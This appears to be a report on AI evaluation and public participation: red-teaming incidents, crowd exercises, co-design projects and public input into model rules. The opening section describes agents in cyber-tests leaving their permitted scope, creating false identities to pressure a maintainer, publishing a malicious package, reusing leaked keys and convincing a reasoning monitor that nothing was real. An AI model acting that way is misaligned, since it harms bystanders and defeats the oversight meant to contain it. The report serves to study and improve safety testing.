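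AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that were outside the task and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained the software project, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human alertness had prevented it.

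The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off the providers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. This cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet.

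Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do it again, because the runs were not independent and one agent's misconduct could make a later agent's more likely. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another company's agent had left in public view.

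Other companies had problems similar to AISI's. On 29 July a security company called Irregular told OpenAI about a test in which models had broken into a real website. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real web address. According to the email company Paubox, OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that models in one of its own hacking tests had found a way onto the internet. There they identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the test.

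Anthropic found four similar incidents in tests that one outside partner built for it. It disclosed three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of test runs, and found the fourth in August among records the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

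Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures because it accepted its models' written reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and added stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

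AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own incident after recreating the test in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

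### What the testers and companies changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), resumed most testing around the start of October after making three changes. Agents now have much tighter limits on internet access, software monitors each run as it happens, and staff have revised how they design the tests and their environments. In July, only general security monitoring had caught the problem, after the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had also judged open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and admits it was too slow to reconsider.

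Outside testing also needs clear agreement between tester and provider. According to a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. OpenAI promised to review how it settles scope, internet access, reduced safeguards, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

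The incidents also showed that Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed behaviour this severe. Anthropic has added a test that closely resembles the accidents, a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without leaving its permitted area. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. This is a clear improvement, but 30% is a high rate for attacks on bystanders. The test was also simulated, and each time a newer model misbehaved, it had first said it believed the setting was simulated.

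Fixes have also been uneven across the industry. In September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the same general kind more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A tester who relies on one AI to review another's explanations could make the same mistake Anthropic's staff made in July.

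### Exercises open to the public

Government institutes employ specialists for red teaming, but other organisers have invited almost anyone to take part. The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to attack language models from eight companies. They chose from challenges such as extracting hidden information and producing misinformation, and held over 17,000 conversations in total. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped to run the event, later published a report on it, and other exercises have followed the same format.

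In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe three exercises that Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. Several of these researchers worked for the organisers, so they are partly assessing their own work. The first exercise was part of Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a pilot run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three invented settings, trying to get harmful advice from a meal planner, find factual errors and nonsensical itineraries in a travel adviser's answers, and make a film and television guide reveal plot twists.

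These settings show that a product can fail in ways security specialists don't usually look for. A spoiler endangers nobody, but it breaks the one promise made to users of such a guide. Kennedy and colleagues report the design and enrolment, but not how often participants succeeded or whether anyone changed the models.

The organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers and took it to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security, in October 2024. Four companies had applied to have their models or products tested. The targets included software that turns text into video and software that answers questions about documents. Two teams tried to make them fail in six categories of risk. They also had to judge whether NIST's published list of generative AI risks was a useful guide for red teamers.

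Kennedy and colleagues do not name the government partner or give results. Wired reported in August 2025 that the partner was NIST, that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the products misbehave, and that NIST had never published its report on the exercise. The companies may have fixed some of these failures privately, but no one else, including other companies with similar products, could use the findings.

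Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, ran the third exercise with Humane Intelligence. Participants from nine countries in the Asia-Pacific region, some online and some in person, tested language models for cultural bias in nine languages. This exercise had the clearest public result of the three. Its data helped build new tests for models, and the Singaporean government is following up on areas that the exercise showed need more work.

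Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered prizes to attract a larger crowd in spring 2025. In 44 realistic situations, members of the public tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them succeeded, or about one in 30. Like other red-teaming results, this rate does not show how often the agents fail in ordinary use. The organisers made a standard test from the strongest attacks and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

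### Whether a crowd finds what experts miss

Supporters of public exercises argue that a company's own team is too uniform to find every kind of failure. Kennedy and colleagues add that such teams tend to favour categories of harm that developers wrote, and that general lists of harms often don't fit the values and language of the place where people will use a product. They conclude that a diverse public can find what these teams and lists miss.

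That is plausible, but none of these exercises tested it. To test it, an organiser would have to give a varied crowd and a team of experts the same product, access and amount of time, and then count the serious failures that only one group found. Otherwise, a crowd's long list of findings could simply result from many people spending many hours on the problem.

The selection of the CAMLIS team through ARIA shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The organisers picked people by their ARIA scores, which depended on producing failures the organisers had already defined. The team was probably diverse, as Kennedy and colleagues describe it, but this method favours skilled attackers over people who know about an unusual kind of harm and are bad at breaking into systems.

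The case for public red teaming is strongest in Singapore. A red teamer who doesn't speak a language can't recognise an insult or a stereotype in it, however skilled she is at jailbreaks. But a company could also get that knowledge of language and culture by hiring a few native speakers from each country. A crowd adds something more only if people from the same country notice different things. They often will, since age, religion and class affect what a person finds offensive, but the published account of the exercise doesn't measure this.

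Having many participants matters less than it did in 2023. A crowd can make enough attempts to find a rare failure, but software can now do that more cheaply, and OpenAI's automated attacker has beaten human contestants at planting instructions for an AI agent. In contests like Gray Swan's, where a computer can tell whether an attack worked, people may soon add little. They are more likely to be needed to find failures that nobody has defined yet. Exercises that award points for a fixed list of failures give participants little reason to look for others.

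Experts can examine a system in more depth than the public can. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent required people who understood both the software and the model and who kept working on two flaws that looked harmless. Someone with 50 minutes at a laptop would have had little chance of finding it. Anthropic similarly distinguishes public bounty programmes, which bring in many varied reports, from specialist teams, which find complex attacks that take deep technical knowledge.

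Critics also object that public exercises may give people no real influence and merely collect free data from them. How much influence participants have depends largely on who decides what counts as a failure, the question that Singh and colleagues left open. In most of the exercises described here, the organisers decided this by choosing the settings and the scoring, and participants supplied the attacks. Kennedy and colleagues hope that such exercises will help civil society set the agenda for AI, but participants can't do that if they may only attack what is on the organisers' list.

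Taking part can still be worthwhile for people who want to learn the skill, win a prize or make a product safer. Supplying data can do good too, as the Singaporean tests suggest. But to have influence, participants would need to be able to add a kind of harm to the list, and to hear afterwards what the provider fixed and why it did not fix the rest. CAMLIS came closest to letting participants add harms, because it asked them to judge the government's list of risks as well as the products. According to Wired, they found shortcomings in the list, but NIST did not publish the report that included their criticism.

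## Co-design with the people who use a tool or are affected by it

Co-design can involve the public before a product exists, while the designers can still change what it does or drop the idea. Members of the public who join a red-teaming exercise usually attack a product that has already been built. Co-design also calls for different knowledge. A benefits claimant can explain how irregular her pay is and what happens when a payment comes late, even if she has no idea how to break a chatbot.

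### How a co-design process runs

The organisers first decide whom to invite. The people who operate a tool are often not the ones harmed by its mistakes. For example, caseworkers would operate a tool for screening benefit claims, but its errors would mostly harm claimants. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend hearing from both groups and from whoever decides whether to adopt the tool.

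Critics object that the people who attend are rarely typical, because they have a free afternoon and often already know the organisers. This is a serious problem if the organisers use the session to measure public opinion, but less serious if they use it to find faults. One shift worker would have been enough to reveal the problem with the benefits chatbot's question about monthly income, though the city would need a survey or its own records to learn how many claimants it affects.

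Critics say that co-design, like public red teaming, takes people's free work without giving them any influence. Sloane and colleagues (2022) call this "participation washing", according to *Participatory AI*. Organisers should pay participants, but even good pay does not stop a company from ignoring them.

Organisers also need to tell participants which decisions are still open. Delgado and colleagues found that most participation comes late, after developers have settled the core architecture. By then a single workshop may change nothing, and claimants may be able to change the wording of a question but not whether the software scores them.

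In the workshops, participants tell stories about their work, sketch screens on paper or act out a future service. *Recommending With, Not For* describes these activities as ways to create a setting that is equally unfamiliar to designers and users. Paper sketches also take little effort to redraw.

The next step is to turn what people say into something a tester can check. Holmes and colleagues give the example of a rail company that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. A manager asks whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity. Someone else asks whether staff will rely on it too much. The organisers then work out what evidence would answer each question. They can examine the rankings on a computer, but they have to watch recruiters at work to see whether they stop reading after the first few names. Software can summarise a company's written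 policies, but people usually reveal unwritten shortcuts and time pressure only in conversation.

A finished test case for the invented benefits chatbot might look like this. Suppose the income limit is $2,000 a month. A claimant earned $3,600 over the past eight weeks, which averages $1,950 a month, but she made $2,300 in her best four weeks. If workshop participants have agreed that anything within 10% of the limit is borderline, the chatbot should refer her to a caseworker. Testers can enter her figures before every release.

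The designers then build a prototype, let a small group use it for real tasks and bring the results back to the participants. This lets the participants respond to things they couldn't foresee in the workshop and check whether the designers understood what they meant.

### Being consulted and sharing in the decision

An organiser can carry out all these steps and still keep control of every important decision. Power was uneven even in the Scandinavian tradition. According to *Recommending With, Not For*, project leaders might choose the aims and the team, designers made the technical choices, and ordinary users influenced the design mainly by trying prototypes and persuading the designers. According to *Participatory AI*, Corbett and colleagues (2023) placed most of the recent AI projects they examined on the lower rungs of Arnstein's ladder, which ranks public participation by how much power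 people get.

Birhane and colleagues (2022) argue that the people most affected by AI should be at the centre of its development. *Participatory AI* replies that their framework lacks concrete methods for involving people directly. One practical step would be to write down, before the first meeting, which decisions participants will make, which they will only advise on, and who must respond to their advice.

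The decision not to build a tool is probably the hardest to share with the people who would use it or be affected by it, because the team already has a budget and a plan by the time anyone asks them. Sharing that decision is easier for a product built for one city or clinic than for the general-purpose model underneath, which a single company supplies to all its customers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

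Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), which came from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

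The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city had reason to be careful because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm.

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council said that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory and objected to the use of personal data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate because only about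 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In response to the council, the city removed age and other variables that could introduce bias from the model. It then carried on with the project, which the council had no power to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but rejecting every version would still be an answer to whether the city should build the model at all.

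It is less clear whether that answer should have bound the city. Nobody had elected the Participation Council, and other residents also have an interest in how the city spends welfare money. The elected city council could have decided after considering the recipients' advice. But its members only heard about the project in March 2023, when the city had already been working on it for years.

#### Testing for bias

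In May 2022 the city ran its first model on past applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

Whether a model is biased depends on what the tester compares. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Comparison | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
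|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share it flags among people who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The results conflict because the groups differed in the share of applications that needed investigation, which the figures imply was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. These rates rest on investigators' judgements, which may also be biased.

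No adjustment can make all four rows equal while those rates differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. The second and third rows use the same count of mistakes, but the second divides it by the whole group and the third only by the people who needed no investigation, so they can't both be equal across groups. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would carry the same burden of mistaken investigations. That choice is reasonable, but it is a value judgement rather than a technical one, so benefit recipients could have helped to make it.

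To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less. Among people who had not, it did the opposite. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city did not try to correct a bias against men.

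The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

#### The pilot and the end of the project

The city then piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications, ending in August 2023. Lighthouse found that the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model also led to more investigations, which were barely more likely to find a problem than the caseworkers' investigations were.

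In its own, more favorable account, the city states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse is more convincing on performance because it published its data and code and offers an explanation. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, so the threshold for a flag was probably too low.

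"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The women's rate would be 22% higher, but the gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about three points, so it could be chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be too large to dismiss as chance. Either way, the city could not show that the model treated people equally, which was its condition for continuing.

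In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved the project.

In Amsterdam, the recipients gave their answer within about six months, and the city took another 20 months to reach the same decision. This example weighs against the common objection that co-design is slow.

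That decision also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers with biases of their own. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept because many of the objections to the model also applied to the caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the burden of reporting every change in circumstances. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser who had also urged the city to stop, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. If the city had begun by asking recipients which problem to solve, it might have built such an algorithm instead.

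### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians influenced the tool's design.

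In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. Penda reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions. The second version therefore ran automatically. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell marked optional advice, and a red warning stayed on the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

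Getting the timing right took several attempts. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and retracting it was awkward. The designers changed the tool so that it checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next. They added the green tick after noticing that clinicians waited in case a warning appeared.

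Clinicians also complained about irrelevant warnings. Through surveys and online discussions, Penda learned that the tool was prompting clinicians for details its clinics did not routinely collect and for tests they could not perform. Penda rewrote the model's instructions in response. Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the advice came too late to be useful when many people used the tool at once. This problem had not shown up before launch. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

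The clinicians influenced the design, but Penda's managers decided what to change and tracked how often each clinician left a red warning unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the warnings left them unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues who couldn't. Although clinicians had helped to shape the warnings, the rate fell substantially only after managers put pressure on them through coaching and by showing each one how they ranked against their peers.

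#### What the studies found

Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not, between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians within each clinic. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14.

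The results call for caution because OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors. The doctors also judged care from written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

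*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured patients' health more carefully. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show that the tool improved patients' health, though it could have missed a modest benefit.

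Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about one in five. In this trial, they had no extra incentives to use the advice, which may be one reason the effect on patients was small.

Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the problem on any other day. A trial of this size would be unlikely to measure the value of catching such rare problems. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

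### Blind testers and Be My Eyes

Be My Eyes is a Danish company whose app connects blind and low-vision people to sighted volunteers, who describe what the phone's camera shows. In 2023 it worked with OpenAI on Be My AI, which uses a model instead of volunteers to describe photographs. The GPT-4V system card, OpenAI's September 2023 safety report on that model, states that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the product from March to early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

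The testers reported that the product sometimes made basic mistakes with great confidence, such as telling one of them about a dish that was not on the menu. According to the system card, such errors became rarer and less severe during the test, and testers noticed that the product got better at reading text. The card gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the product to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross a street.

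Blind testers know best which descriptions they need, but they often can't check whether a description matches the picture. They will find out that the tool missed a dish on a menu when the waiter corrects them, but they may never learn that it got the colour of a shirt wrong. To find errors that blind testers can't detect, a company also needs sighted people to compare the tool's answers with the photographs.

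The testers also asked for descriptions of people's faces, which the companies had been reluctant to provide. Sighted people get this information by looking, but software that analyses faces can invade privacy or give biased descriptions. Partly because of the testers' comments, OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe faces without naming anyone. The testers showed that refusing to describe faces also does harm, whereas a red team would probably have treated any description of a face as a risk to reduce. The strangers in the photographs had an interest in the decision too, but they were not among the testers.

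### A business-plan tool in Pittsburgh

BizChat, a much smaller project, is an AI tool that helps people write business plans. In *Towards Designing for Resilience*, Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026) describe introducing it at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh that provides shared equipment and training. Earlier workshops with local entrepreneurs had shown that some typed with two fingers and had little time for lessons about AI. The designers therefore let users dictate and had the tool ask about their business, so that users did not have to write prompts.

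They then held four workshops between January and August 2025. The tool was used by 48 people, including some who had heard about it from others. Anyone could use it fully without sharing data with the researchers, and 18 people chose to do so. This option gives participants real control over one decision, and it partly addresses the complaint that researchers take data from communities for free.

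In interviews, two people said that BizChat had cut the time they needed to draft a plan from six months to an hour or less. One of them, a jewellery and clothing designer, used her plan to get into a major fashion event, after a friend helped with the financial projections. Others had doubts. If someone already had a detailed website, BizChat drew on it and skipped most of its questions. A designer with 15 years in business got an instant plan this way, but he had wanted to think through his options. According to usage records, people made fewer than one manual edit each on average, which suggests that many accepted their first draft.

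The workshops' publicity emphasised business planning and did not make AI's role clear. The organisers hoped this would attract people who felt anxious about the technology. The communications director of another makerspace, who avoids AI on principle, objected that this publicity made it harder for people to refuse AI and helped to normalise it. Romero Lauro and colleagues accept the criticism and recommend that future workshops mention AI from the start.

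The researchers did not formally assess the quality of the plans, and they interviewed only ten people, mostly workshop participants who had agreed to a follow-up. The project is better evidence of how people reacted to the tool than of whether it helped their businesses.

### Separating co-design from the tool

None of these projects measured the effect of co-design separately. Both studies of AI Consult compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, so any reduction in errors would combine the effects of GPT-4o, the clinicians' suggestions and the managers' coaching. The fall in unresolved warnings after the first month doesn't isolate the effect of co-design either, because clinicians were also gaining experience.

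A direct test would give some clinicians the version from before their colleagues' suggestions were added and others the version from after, with the same model and coaching. Penda's tool already has a "shadow mode" that checks the notes and records warnings without showing them to anyone. Penda could cheaply run both versions this way on the same visits and ask doctors which warnings were worth having. It would still need a live trial to learn which version clinicians act on.

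Even with that comparison, co-design would get credit for improvements that other methods might have produced. Penda found the slow responses by watching people work, which any competent design team could do without giving users a say in the design. A fairer comparison would be with a professional team that had the same time and money to improve the tool but didn't have users as partners.

Comparing versions of a tool would not resolve some objections. Amsterdam's Participation Council argued that it was wrong to score every applicant to catch a few. A more accurate model would have flagged fewer applicants by mistake but still scored all of them.

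## Public and professional input into general-purpose models

Amsterdam could ask welfare recipients about Smart Check, and Penda Health could ask its clinicians about AI Consult, because both knew whom their tools would affect. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know this, because almost anyone may use a product built on the model or be judged by one, and many of those products don't exist yet when training begins. Mushkani and colleagues want communities to have a veto over AI systems they will have to live with, but it is hard to see who would hold that veto over a model that clinics, banks and newspapers all use.

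Asking people useful questions about a model is also harder when its uses are unknown. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high-school teacher, who can judge the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom more easily than she can say whether a model should prioritize being respectful or conveying clear intentions.

### How input becomes behaviour

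Companies that have tried to involve the public follow roughly the same steps. They collect statements about how the model should behave, or ratings of sample answers. They work out where people agree and turn the agreement into written rules. Then they train the model on the rules or test whether it follows them.

When people vote on statements such as "AI should be respectful", their votes translate almost directly into rules, but they can't see how a rule will affect a particular conversation. Rating answers avoids this problem, since someone who compares two answers about a conspiracy theory sees exactly what she is choosing, but someone else then has to infer the rule behind her choice.

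### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with statements that Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. They recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had problems with its data.

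Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that this kind of training could not meet, such as that the AI should report illegal activity, which left 275 statements.

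Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the estimated share of supporters in one group by the share in the other:

consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the rules, which it would reach with, for example, 85% support in each group. Suppose 65% of participants belong to group A and the rest to group B. If 86% of each group support a statement, it scores 0.74 and gets in. If 95% of group A and 70% of group B support it, overall support is still 86%, but the score is only 0.665 and the statement is left out. The organisers set the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, to match the number in the rules Anthropic was already using for its Claude models.

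They merged similar statements and rephrased them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers against such instructions, and its judgements replace some of the human ratings used in training.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their rules, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's own. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well in tests of general knowledge (72.3% with the public's rules and 72.4% with Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Another test measured whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. The model with the public's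 rules was less biased in all nine categories, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

Human raters saw little difference between the models. The largest gap was 22 points, which on the usual scale means one model wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

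The model with the public's rules also matched the opinions of every American political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may well want a chatbot to stay out of politics even though they have political views themselves.

The change in rules probably caused the drop in bias, because everything else was the same, though the experiment was small, with only one training run for each list. It is less clear that the public had to write the rules. Anthropic's staff could have added a rule about disability themselves, but they hadn't, which is a reason to ask the public. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether the model obeyed its new rules, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual rules.

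*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but describes it as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the consensus score lets a smaller group keep out a rule it dislikes. But the score also removes contested questions from the list. Suresh and colleagues object that the organisers dropped controversial statements, such as those about whether the AI should put the individual or the collective good first. Users will still ask questions that depend on that choice, and the model's answers will then depend on the rest of its training.

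### OpenAI's survey and its written rules

OpenAI used ratings instead. In February 2025 it reported that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking.

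OpenAI compared people's rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the document, and people agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. If the figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the figure also depends on how GPT-5 interprets the document, since many of the document's rules leave room for judgement.

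The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's preferences and explanations and drafted changes. The researcher realised that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The proposals then went through internal review.

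One change OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, reproduces the wording. The Model Spec already allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. In the new text, OpenAI clarifies that this means content for a broad audience, which may concern any topic, including a particular politician, party or campaign.

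OpenAI did not adopt two larger changes, according to OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but postponed it, saying it needed more research and product work to offer it responsibly.

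The reason for refusing tailored political content is good, but the survey was badly suited to revealing it. The danger comes from sending millions of persuasive messages, and a single one may look harmless to someone ranking four answers. OpenAI could have explained this risk to the participants and asked again. It also did not check its final proposals with them, so it can't be sure that the adopted wording is what they meant.

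OpenAI added the resulting changes to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes list no further round of public input and give other reasons, such as the needs of teenage users, for the updates in October and December 2025 and August 2026. In March 2026 the company said it was still investing in collective alignment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

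A new rule matters only if the model follows it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec or teach behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI simultaneously released tests that cover as many of the rules as possible, and it reports that newer models comply better. These tests partly fill the gap that Anthropic's experiment left.

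### Clinicians and conversations about distress

OpenAI's work with clinicians was more closely tied to training. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part over a few months. They wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of answers from different models, or advised on the overall approach. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, used them to train and test the model, and had outside experts review its definitions.

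The work changed the product and the written rules as well as the model. OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and redirected sensitive conversations to safer models. It extended the Model Spec's section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people.

Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the new GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests and estimated the change in real conversations:

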